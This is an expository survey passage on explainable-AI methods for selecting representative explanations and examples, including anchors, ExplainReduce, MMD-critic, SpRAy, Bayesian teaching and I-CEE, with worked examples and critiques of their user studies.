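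How many cases a few rules cover depends on the model. In *Nothing Else Matters*, the best two anchors covered 65% of the input space for a model of incomes and 81% for a model of hospital readmissions. Ribeiro and colleagues note that these conditions favored anchors, since both models behaved simply over much of the data. For the 2018 re-arrest model, ten anchors covered only about half of the cases.

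### Where anchors fall short

An anchor needs many conditions near a decision boundary, because almost any change to the input there changes the output. In an example from the 2018 paper, the income model predicts that a man earns more than $50,000, with a probability of only 0.57. His record has 12 features, and his anchor has nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this anchor shows little except that the case is close, and that a LIME explanation may be more useful here, as long as the reader does not generalise from it. Predictions of very rare classes can have the same problem. Such narrow rules add almost nothing to case coverage, so a user who relies on the pick step may never see how the model decides close cases.

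Two chosen rules can also apply to the same case and predict different outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, because anchors are precise and the pick step prefers rules with little overlap. Conflicts are also limited if both rules reach 95% precision on the validation cases. At least one rule is wrong wherever they conflict, and each is wrong on at most 5% of its own cases, so the number of conflicts can't exceed 5% of the two rules' case counts added together. If one rule applies to 200 cases and the other to 100, they conflict on at most 15. The precision guarantee covers variants rather than real cases, however, so there could be more conflicts. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user to any conflict and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

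The method also depends on the variants being realistic enough. An anchor for a photograph of a beagle consists of a few patches of the dog, and the variants show those patches over unrelated pictures, some of them under water or attached to a human body. The model still recognises a beagle, but the anchor is of no use for comparing explanations across images. As with SP-LIME, the patches of one photograph do not occur in others, so the rule covers no other cases.

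An anchor explains one output at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a translation program produced a particular word, but left explaining whole sentences to future work.

### Other ways to decide that an explanation applies

Many local explanations are not rules. To use case coverage with them, somebody has to decide when an explanation applies to a case.

One option is to define coverage by distance. In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, a local explanation covers every data point within a fixed radius of the input it explains. Its *fidelity* is the share of those points on which it reproduces the model's output. The task is to cover as many points as possible with at most $B$ explanations, each with a fidelity of at least $\varphi$. The paper constrains the lowest fidelity instead of the average because its applications are medical, where a minimum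 standard matters.

It writes the task as an *integer program* instead of choosing explanations greedily. An integer program is a set of linear inequalities over variables that, here, can only be 0 or 1. One variable indicates whether explanation $i$ is in the set, another whether point $j$ is covered, and a third whether explanation $i$ covers point $j$. Commercial software can then search for the exact best set. With $n$ points there are $n^2$ variables of the third kind, or a million for 1,000 points, so large datasets take a lot of computation.

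The inequalities also allow an explanation to leave out points inside its circle, though it can't cover any outside. Suppose $\varphi = 0.9$ and an explanation is right on only 60 of the 100 points in its circle. The software can count those 60 and six of the wrong ones as covered, ignore the other 34, and report a fidelity of 91%. Adding an inequality that requires every point inside the circle to be counted would prevent this.

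The paper tested the method on data from 779 people in a study of Parkinson's disease, and on sensor data from 14 older people getting in and out of bed. The method covered more points than submodular pick or anchors at every budget, as expected, since it maximises that count directly. The comparison with decision trees that imitate the whole model is more informative. When the model sorted people into five groups by how their disease progressed, the trees covered everybody with about 70% fidelity, while the integer program reached 90% fidelity but covered only 40 to 50% of the data. When the model only predicted whether somebody had Parkinson's, the trees did at least as well on both fidelity and coverage. So partial coverage is worth considering mainly when the model is too complicated for a single simple model to imitate well.

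*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges explanations instead of selecting them. It starts with one local rule per explained case, then looks for the two rules, or sets of rules, that are most similar. Similarity is the number of cases that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers. In the ten-case example, A and B share four of six cases, a similarity of 0.67, while A and D share none. GLocalX would therefore try to merge A and B, whereas submodular pick discards B as redundant. It keeps a merge only if doing so does not worsen a score that rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and it repeats this process until no merge helps. Finally, it removes the rules that reproduce the model's outputs poorly.

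The resulting rules can be more general than any local explanation, but they are no longer tied to particular examples, so a user who wants to see how the model handles real cases would have to find cases that illustrate the rules. The same is true of *CFIRE* (2025), which builds rules from sets of features that recur in many local explanations.

### Keeping the local models that predict best

Seppäläinen and colleagues use error instead of distance to decide whether an explanation applies to a case. Their procedure, ExplainReduce, treats every local explanation as a small model that can predict the output for any case, including cases far from the one it came from. In earlier work, they had noticed that neighbouring local models often explain a case almost as well as its own local model does, which suggested that most of the explanations were redundant.

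The procedure fills a table with the error of every local model $i$ on every case $j$. A local model covers a case if its error there is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, wherever the case lies. The greedy method then uses this table to choose a few models for one of three objectives.

- *Max Coverage* maximises $C(S)$, the share of cases that at least one chosen model covers.
- *Min Loss* minimises $L(S)$, the average error when each case uses whichever chosen model fits it best.
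- *Balanced* combines the two by maximising

$$U(S) = \lambda\, C(S) + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{L_0 - L(S)}{L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is the average error of a simple baseline and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5.

Max Coverage and Min Loss can disagree sharply. Suppose there are four cases, the tolerance is 0.2 and only one model can be selected. Model P has errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and model Q has an error of 0.3 on every case. Max Coverage selects P, which covers three cases while Q covers none. Min Loss selects Q, whose average error is 0.3, compared with 0.575 for P. With a baseline error of 1, Balanced also selects P, which scores 0.59 to Q's 0.35. Which choice is better depends on whether the user would rather have explanations that fit most cases well or explanations that never have a large error.

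The greedy guarantee holds for all three objectives, but for Min Loss it applies to the reduction in error from the baseline, so the remaining error can still be well above the minimum. Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the greedy method on four datasets by choosing five of 100 LIME explanations, which can be done in about 75 million ways. The greedy choices achieved 97% to 99% of the maximum coverage. Their error on the training data was 1.25 to 2.1 times the minimum, though on new data the difference shrank to a fifth or less.

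The main experiments used twelve datasets, six for predicting numbers and six for predicting classes. They cover air quality, life expectancy, used-car prices, the properties of small molecules, incomes, spam and signals from a telescope. The black boxes ranged from neural networks to random forests. On many of these datasets, five local models predicted the black box's outputs on new data about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five made little difference. All three objectives did better than choosing explanations at random. Min Loss and Balanced had the lowest errors, and Balanced covered nearly as many cases as Max Coverage.

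Generating local explanations for a random sample of a few hundred cases was also enough, which avoids much of the work of explaining every case first. Results were similar for a wide range of values of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$.

In one case study, the black box classified jets of particles from simulated collisions by whether a quark or a gluon had produced them. ExplainReduce picked four linear models from 500, and their weights agreed with physical theory, with wider jets, for instance, counting as evidence of a gluon. On artificial data built from four known linear models, the chosen models also came close to the true ones. The paper reports no test with people, and a set of explanations counts as easy to interpret if it is small.

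The low errors also depend on matching each case to the right local model. For cases in the table, the procedure can use the black box's output to select the best fit. For a new case, it finds the nearest training case and uses that case's model. A person given only five linear models has neither the table nor the distances, so she can't see where each explanation applies, which was the objection raised in 2018. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their objectives ignore where in the data each chosen model's cases lie. Anchors cover fewer cases to avoid this problem, whereas one of the chosen models may serve cases so scattered that there is no short description of where it applies.

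The income data suggest that matching cases to local models matters even when a computer does it. On new cases, one linear model for the whole dataset predicted the black box better than the full collection of local models, even though it was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of cases. On the training cases, where the matching uses the known outputs, the local models predicted better.

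Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the Balanced version with three of the alternatives.

| Method | What it does with the explanations | Where it works | Time on the income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainReduce | Selects by error and coverage | Any explanation that can predict | Seconds |
| Submodular pick | Selects by feature coverage | Explanations with feature weights | Seconds |
| GLocalX | Merges similar rules | Rules, classification only | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |
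| Integer program | Selects by distance and fidelity | Classification, with a sensible distance | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |

ExplainReduce matched or beat the other methods on error and coverage almost everywhere, though GLocalX had a slight advantage on the telescope data. The result against submodular pick means less than it seems to, because the test measured how well the chosen explanations predict the black box. Only ExplainReduce is designed to optimise that directly, while submodular pick selects explanations that show important features. The comparison with GLocalX is inconclusive because, as Seppäläinen and colleagues point out, the local rules were such weak predictors that every method could match the full set with very few of them.

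### Concepts that many images share

ExplainReduce also doesn't cover images, since all twelve datasets are tables. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make explanations of different images comparable by expressing them in words, as concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" that can occur in many photographs. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation of an image. The researchers find these directions by translating between the model's representation and that of CLIP, a second model that represents images and captions in the same space.

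They then *erase* concepts from the representation of an image and see whether the output changes. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the output the same when all the others are erased. For a photograph of a ship, "harbour" alone may be enough. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the output. Testing every combination would take too long, so the algorithms rely on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original. Canizales and colleagues offer some experimental support for this assumption.

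Each explanation is for a *behaviour*, a group of images that the model treats in the same way, such as cars that it recognises correctly or trucks that it mistakes for something else. An explanation covers an image if it is valid for that image. The greedy method picks a small set of explanations. For each of the four behaviours in the main experiments, at least one of three erasure methods produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. The next best method usually needed no more than ten. No erasure method was best for all the behaviours.

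Covering every case with five explanations was an easier task than covering half the cases with ten anchors, for several reasons. The five explanations cover only one behaviour, which is a small part of what a model does. The classifiers in the study distinguish ten classes, so at five explanations per class, a user would need up to 50 just for the correct predictions. The groups were also small, with at most 700 images and often fewer than 100 for mistakes. Finally, the anchor search returns one rule per case, while an image can have hundreds of valid concept explanations, which makes it easier to find one that many images share. With one combination of algorithms, correctly classified cars had an average of 548 abductive explanations each. One of the algorithms looks for shared explanations directly, by taking explanations from some images and testing them on the others.

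Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones, just as anchors with fewer conditions apply more widely. Coverage was also very uneven, as it is for anchors. A few explanations applied to many images, and many others applied to hardly any.

Some of the explanations that covered the most cases made no obvious sense. For satellite images of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly, the five explanations with the highest individual coverage included "fairy" and "coal". These might expose a real flaw in how the model recognises fields, or they might be artefacts of the concept directions or of the erasure, which can disturb concepts that it should leave alone. Canizales and colleagues suspect that differences in plausibility between models partly reflect how well the translation to CLIP works. We can't tell flaws from artefacts by case coverage, because an artefact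 that affects every image scores as highly as a genuine reason.

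## Choosing typical cases together with the exceptions

Choosing examples by coverage score tends to leave unusual cases until last or omit them. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that users need to see these cases as well as typical ones, because typical examples alone rarely convey what a complicated collection of data is like. They call a typical example a *prototype* and an example that the prototypes represent badly a *criticism*.

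Part of the argument for including exceptions is psychological. People often reason from remembered cases, with firefighters as the standard example, but they also over-generalise. Somebody who has seen five ordinary photographs of spaniels will expect every spaniel to look like that. A few well-chosen exceptions show where that expectation fails.

### How MMD-critic chooses

Their method, MMD-critic, starts from a *kernel*, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two data points are. A common choice is $k(x,y) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and prototypes $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

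$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i,z_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the data, minus twice the average similarity between the data and the prototypes, plus the average similarity within the prototypes. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when prototypes resemble many data points, and the last term raises it when prototypes resemble each other. The algorithm adds prototypes greedily, each time choosing the one that leaves the smallest discrepancy.

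Suppose a collection has ten photographs of spaniels: six outdoors, three indoors and one of a dog in a costume. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the similarity be 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Some of the possible sets of three prototypes score as follows.

| Three prototypes | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Three outdoors | 0.260 |
| Two outdoors, one indoors | 0.016 |
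| One of each kind | 0.127 |

The best set of three photographs matches the proportions of the data as closely as possible, so it leaves out the dog in the costume. A coverage score would be highest for a set with one photograph of each kind, because a second outdoor photograph would add nothing to the score.

The criticisms then make up for what the prototypes leave out. MMD-critic finds them with the *witness function*,

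$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x,z_j),$$

which is the average similarity of $x$ to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. Criticisms are the points where $w$ is furthest from zero. With the best three prototypes, $w$ is −0.07 for outdoor photographs, −0.03 for indoor ones and 0.10 for the costume, so the costume photograph becomes the first criticism. If the user wants several, the algorithm adds a term, the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities between the criticisms. This term drops sharply when two of them are nearly identical.

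A large negative value of $w$ counts as much as a large positive one, so some criticisms may not be exceptions. With only two prototypes, the best pair is one outdoor and one indoor photograph. Indoor photographs then make up half of the prototypes but only 30% of the data, so $w$ is −0.2 for them and 0.1 for the costume. The first criticism would therefore be another indoor photograph. A user who wants only underrepresented cases could rank the points by positive values alone.

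Whether an example is a prototype or a criticism also depends on how many prototypes the user asks for. If the user asks for seven, the best set of prototypes includes the dog in the costume.

The greedy search has the same 63% guarantee as submodular pick, but only under strict conditions. Jitkrittum (2017) lists them in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* One condition is that the similarity between any two different points must be at most $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$ of a point's similarity to itself. The limit is 1/1,177 for ten photographs and less than one in a million for 100. Data that meets this condition has hardly any similar points to summarise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the greedy search finds the best three prototypes in the spaniel example even though the data there is far from meeting it.

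### A summary of the data or of the model

None of these formulas uses the model's output. MMD-critic summarises a dataset, so it would choose the same ten photographs whether the classifier was excellent or useless.

A user can study the model by looking at its output on each chosen example, which shows how it treats typical and unusual inputs. The user can also calculate the kernel from the model's internal representation of the inputs, so that two inputs count as similar if the model processes them similarly. Kim and colleagues list such kernels as future work. They did compare photographs using 2,048 numbers per image from an image network, but they were not trying to explain that network.

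Criticisms chosen without using the model's outputs or its representation only show which inputs are unusual. They may not help someone find the model's faults, because a model may handle an unusual input well and fail on one that looks ordinary.

### The pilot study

Kim and colleagues also ran a study with four men, and Jitkrittum reproduces their account of it. The men had to assign a new photograph to one of six groups of related animals, such as red foxes or kit foxes. Each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice, and worked under all four conditions in a balanced order.

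| What participants saw of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random photographs | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the photographs, 100 per kind of animal | 56% | 1.86 |

The conditions ranked in the order the theory predicts, and strikingly, 100 photographs helped no more than a few random ones. But only four people took part, each answering 18 scored questions, which gives 72 answers, or about 18 per condition. Prototypes with criticisms therefore led to roughly two more correct answers than prototypes alone, and about six more than random photographs.

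NIPS accepted *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* in 2016 and published the reviews, in which two reviewers question what the criticisms contribute. One suggests that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The other regards the search for criticisms as a form of outlier detection and objects that the paper does not compare it with any existing outlier-detection method. Kim and colleagues list an experiment against such methods as future work.

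Participants learned to recognise kinds of animals, so the study is some evidence that exceptions help people understand data. It didn't test whether exceptions help people predict a model's output.

### How often a small set misses a rare fault

Simple arithmetic supports looking at exceptions, even without the pilot study. If a fault affects a share $p$ of all cases, then $B$ random examples include at least one affected case with probability $1-(1-p)^B$.

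| Share of cases with the fault | Ten random examples include at least one | Ten random examples include at least two | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 8.6% | 59 |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 14 |

The third column is there because a single odd output looks like an accident. A user probably needs to see a fault twice before suspecting a pattern, and ten random examples rarely include two instances of a fault that affects one case in twenty.

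Typical examples can be worse than random ones at revealing exceptions. Three random photographs from the spaniel collection include the dog in the costume 30% of the time, but the best three prototypes never do. Adding criticisms fixes this if the affected cases are unusual according to the kernel. If they are similar to the others, MMD-critic does not favor them.

### One group of saliency maps for each strategy

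*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier's fault on ordinary-looking pictures. The classifier, an older type based on Fisher vectors, recognised horses in test photographs with high accuracy, but it relied mainly on a source tag, a small watermark that gives the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection have such a tag in a corner. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the evidence for a horse, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

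The researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A neural network with similarly high accuracy on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed.

One in five horse photographs had the tag, so a random sample of ten would very probably include at least one tagged photograph. Yet people had looked at affected examples in this collection of 9,963 images without noticing anything wrong, just as they had with the newsgroup posts. The fault became visible only in *saliency maps*, overlays that mark the pixels that counted for or against the output.

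Lapuschkin and colleagues made these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and works backwards, layer by layer. At each unit, LRP divides the unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 0.6 and two units contributed 2 and 1 to it, LRP passes 0.4 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

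Experts still had to study such maps one at a time. To reduce the work, the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups.

1. Make a saliency map for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to one common size and shape.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering. This method treats the maps as a network with strong links between similar ones, and looks for parts of the network with only weak links between them.
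4. Check the eigenvalues, a series of numbers that the clustering produces. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

For the horse pictures, this produced four groups. In the first, the classifier relied on a horse and rider. In the second, it relied on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. A person can learn this by looking at a few maps from each group instead of all of them.

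SpRAy also offers a way around a problem that SP-LIME left open for images, the lack of shared columns. Once all the maps are the same size, every position in the grid can serve as a column. But the clustering then compares maps by position, which is presumably why the source tag appears as two groups even though the classifier was doing the same thing in both. If a model relied on an object that can appear anywhere in a picture, such as a saddle, the maps might scatter over many groups or form none.

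Individual maps had already revealed the tag in the horse example, so it does not prove that SpRAy finds anything new. The aeroplane example is better evidence. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of their photographs. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a clue. The researchers missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand, but the clustering then led them to it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. This is only one fault, though, found by experts using their own method.

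In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues knew of only two papers that explored which saliency maps to show users, this one and the LIME paper.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier to find out whether people would notice. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

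The participants were 27 graduate students, each of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They all saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. Eight outputs were correct, but the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether each student had named snow or the background as a clue.

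| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group. The same people answered twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look at the photographs even without the explanations. They may also have assumed that their first answer was wrong because they were asked the same question again. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

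The researchers picked the ten photographs for this experiment by hand and showed every participant the same set. The experiment therefore didn't test a way of choosing examples, though people sometimes cite it alongside SP-LIME.

The composition does show why exceptions are useful. In the eight correct cases, the background matches the animal, so a classifier that recognised wolves would have produced the same outputs as one that detected snow. Only the two errors distinguish one classifier from the other. Twelve students named the snow from the photographs and outputs alone, but if all ten cases had been typical, they could have done little more than guess. If one case in ten were an exception of this kind, 35% of random sets of ten would contain none.

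Alqaraawi and colleagues describe all ten outputs as incorrect. That would have made the test much easier, and ten students are unlikely to have trusted a classifier that was wrong every time.

### When striking examples mislead

Showing exceptions can make them seem more common than they are. If a user sees five prototypes and five criticisms, the criticisms may represent only 1% of the data, but the user may conclude that the model behaves strangely much of the time. Stating how many cases each example represents would help. SpRAy can supply that number because it sorts cases into groups, which can be counted.

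A related problem arises when researchers rank all inputs by one number and look only at the top of the list. This is a common way to study a *neuron*, one of the small units inside a neural network. Researchers run many sentences through the model, pick out the ones on which the neuron is most active, and look for what they have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, strongly suggested that the neuron responds to song titles, or perhaps to sentences with a particular structure. In another dataset, of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. A researcher with only the first dataset would have had no reason to doubt what its top sentences suggested.

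According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, a 2023 survey, the neurons in this experiment showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, so Neuron 221 was not an outlier. The average would be one if every neuron had a single stable meaning, and four if every neuron seemed to mean something new in each dataset.

The survey also reports that sentences from the same dataset lie close together in BERT's internal representation, which suggests an explanation for the illusion. If each dataset occupies its own region, the top sentences are those at the edge of that region in the neuron's direction, and what lies there may be different for every dataset. The survey adds that some directions in BERT do have a more general meaning, so the illusion does not make every such interpretation wrong.

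The ten top sentences out of 58,645 are about 0.02% of the data, and they show very little about how the neuron responds to the rest. Suppose a neuron responds to capitalised phrases of any kind. In a dataset with many questions about music, the ten strongest examples might all be song titles, and a reader might think the neuron responds only to those. Adding sentences with medium and weak activity would probably bring in companies and book titles as well, so the reader could correct that impression.

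The choice of examples also depends on how the sentences are grouped by activity. If the neuron is inactive on 99% of sentences, dividing them into ten equal-sized groups by activity and taking one at random from each gives at least nine examples in which the neuron is inactive, and probably ten. Dividing the range of activity into ten equal steps gives an example at each level that occurs. Neither method protects against an unrepresentative dataset. The song-title explanation of neuron 221 failed only when the researchers tried a second dataset, so the examples should come from more than one.

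## Choosing examples that correct what the user expects

The methods described so far would choose the same examples for a newcomer as for someone who has worked with the model for years. Another view is that the best examples depend on what the user already believes. An example that only confirms her expectations counts toward the limit on how many she can be shown, but doesn't improve her predictions.

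People have expectations about a model before they see any explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked 41 people to predict which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 89 photographs. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, so the classifier was right on only 30 photographs, but participants expected the correct label 73% of the time. The researchers call this *belief projection*, meaning that people assume the AI will judge an image as they would. A teacher who knows this can skip the many cases where the AI does judge as the user would.

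### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching turns this view into a formula. It grew out of research on how people teach each other, and Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, proposed it as a general way to explain AI systems. It needs a target $\Theta$, which is what the user should come to believe about the model, and a *learner model*, a program that estimates what the user would believe after seeing a set of examples $D$. The probability of choosing $D$ is

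$$P_T(D \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid D)\,P(D)}{\sum_{D'} P_L(\Theta \mid D')\,P(D')}.$$

Here $P_L(\Theta \mid D)$ is how strongly the modelled learner believes the target after seeing $D$, and $P(D)$ is a preference fixed in advance, such as one for small sets. The denominator adds up the same product over all candidate sets, so the probabilities sum to one. Without a preference, the formula reduces to $P_T(D \mid \Theta) \propto P_L(\Theta \mid D)$. A designer can draw a set at random with these probabilities or take the most probable one.

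The term $P_L(\Theta \mid D)$ depends on the user's earlier beliefs. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the learner's prior belief in the target multiplied by the probability of seeing these examples if the target is true.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier detects snow instead of wolves, like the one in the husky experiment. A user assigns a probability of 0.2 to the model using snow and 0.8 to it using the animal. Showing her a husky on grass that the model labels "husky" leaves the first probability at 0.2, because that output is equally likely under both hypotheses.

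A husky in snow with the output "wolf" is different. Suppose this output has a probability of 0.9 if the model looks at snow and 0.1 if it looks at the animal. Her belief in snow then becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

If these two photographs were the only candidates, the formula would choose the husky in snow with a probability of 0.78. A second photograph of the same kind would raise her belief to 0.95. Someone whose belief started at 0.02 would reach only 0.16 after one photograph and 0.62 after two.

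With two possible accounts, the starting belief affects how many examples a user needs but not which example is best. With a third account, such as "light coats count as wolves", it can also affect which example is best. Ann and Ben both give snow a probability of 0.2. Ann gives 0.7 to the animal and 0.1 to the coat, while Ben gives 0.1 to the animal and 0.7 to the coat. Each account again gives a probability of 0.9 to the outputs it predicts and 0.1 to the others. Two photographs would change their belief in snow as follows.

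| Photograph, with the output "wolf" | Ann's belief in snow | Ben's belief in snow |
|---|---|---|
| A light-coated husky in snow | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| A dark-coated wolf in snow | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Ann needs the husky, which contradicts her theory about the animal. Ben needs the dark wolf, which looks like an ordinary success to Ann.

Huskies in snow may be rare, so examples chosen to represent the data might not include one. However, Bayesian teaching usually takes its examples from the training data, which can be too narrow. In the husky experiment, no training photograph could show whether the model relied on the snow or the animal, so a teacher would have needed photographs from outside the training data.

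In simulations, Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, found that data chosen by Bayesian teaching differed markedly from random samples and sped up learning, especially when the learner saw little data. Yang and Shafto describe an earlier experiment that offers some evidence from people. A program sorted images into visual categories, then picked a few images to teach online participants those categories. People who saw the images picked by Bayesian teaching sorted new images more accurately than people who saw the most typical ones. Learning categories that a program has found is fairly close to learning how a classifier behaves.

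### Testing it on an image classifier

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of Bayesian teaching for explaining a classifier. The AI was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. On each of 150 questions, participants saw a photograph and predicted which of two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", the AI had chosen. The AI was wrong on 100 of the questions, and participants received no feedback. The analysis covers 631 people in 15 conditions, which differed in whether participants saw the category names, saliency maps and examples.

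In the conditions with examples, each question came with four training photographs, two from each category. The learner model used the same network as the AI but had to infer the two categories from those four photographs. The researchers counted a set as helpful if the learner model gave the AI's answer with a probability above 0.8 after seeing it. There were about $10^{11}$ possible sets per question, so they searched roughly a million.

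The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the category names, and 66 people who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps.

| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | No explanation | Helpful examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Questions the AI got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

The explanations made people more suspicious of the AI, which helped on this test because the AI was wrong on two-thirds of the questions. If the AI had been right on two-thirds of them instead, and people had answered each kind of question equally well, the two groups would have scored 67.7% and 67.3%. With an AI that is right nine times out of ten, the group with explanations would have scored about 75%, compared with 80% for the other group. Participants might well answer differently if the AI made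 fewer mistakes, but we can't infer much from the five-point gain about more accurate models.

The examples also contributed less than the main comparison suggests. Across all conditions, people with examples did not predict significantly better than people without them, whether the AI was right or wrong. The saliency maps did help people spot the AI's errors. Helpful examples beat those in a condition labelled "random", but only on questions the AI got right, where the helpful examples mostly confirmed what participants already expected. The researchers suggest that examples help people form an idea of unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier.

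The researchers chose the example sets in the "random" condition so that the modelled learner's probability of reaching the AI's answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1, rather than picking them at random. Many of these sets therefore pointed towards the wrong answer, which made them easier to beat than ordinary random examples. In a separate study, people preferred the helpful sets to the random ones by a small margin and to deliberately misleading ones by a large margin.

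Two features of the design limit how far its results apply to choosing examples for a whole model. First, the examples were meant to convey the AI's answer on one photograph, not a general account such as "it looks at snow", and the program chose new examples for every question with that answer in mind. A user who meets a new input on her own has no such help. Second, the learner model started with no preference between the two categories, although real participants in the same study strongly expected the AI to be right. The program therefore did not use the expectation that the examples were supposed to correct.

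In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried the method with a medical student and seven radiology residents. The AI diagnosed collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, and participants had to predict its diagnosis for eight of them. Before each prediction, they saw four other X-rays with saliency maps: one collapsed lung the AI had found, one it had missed, one healthy lung it had recognised and one it had wrongly flagged. The preference $P(D)$ enforced this mixture. Participants got six of the eight predictions right on average.

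This part of the study had no group without examples, so the result cannot show what the examples contributed. In a second part, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify it for similar images, in one block with examples and in another with only a saliency map. They certified the AI more often when it was right, but the examples made no reliable difference. With eight participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Most decisions matched whether the doctor agreed with the diagnosis.

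### Fitting the choice to one user's expertise

The classifier studies above used one learner model for everybody. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) wanted to choose different examples for different users. Their method, *I-CEE* (Image Classification Explanations tailored to User Expertise), has four steps.

1. Find a set of concepts in the classifier's internal representation, such as colours or shapes that help to separate the classes.
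2. Ask the user to label some images.
3. Give each concept a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights until the classifier, with its concepts scaled in this way, reproduces the user's labels. Weights close to 1 throughout mean that the user reasons much as the classifier does.
4. Score every training image by how much its saliency map lowers the modelled user's confidence in the classifier's output, and show the images with the highest scores.

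Suppose the modelled user gives the classifier's label a probability of 0.6 from the photograph alone and 0.3 once she also sees the map. The score is then 0.3. Bayesian teaching would avoid evidence that makes the target less believable, but Rong and colleagues rely on the *hypercorrection effect*, a finding from psychology that people learn more from correcting a mistake if they were confident in it. They reason that a user who strongly doubts the classifier's label will learn most when she finds out what the label was.

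The method ranks the images one by one, so the top 20 could all correct the same mistake. Submodular pick was designed to avoid this kind of redundancy.

Rong and colleagues first tested I-CEE on simulated users. In one task, the images showed red or orange cubes and cylinders. One user could tell them apart only by colour and another only by shape. The user who relied on colour learned to predict the classifier's output well from examples chosen for that user, but poorly from those chosen for the other user. Examples from Bayesian teaching worked about equally well in either case.

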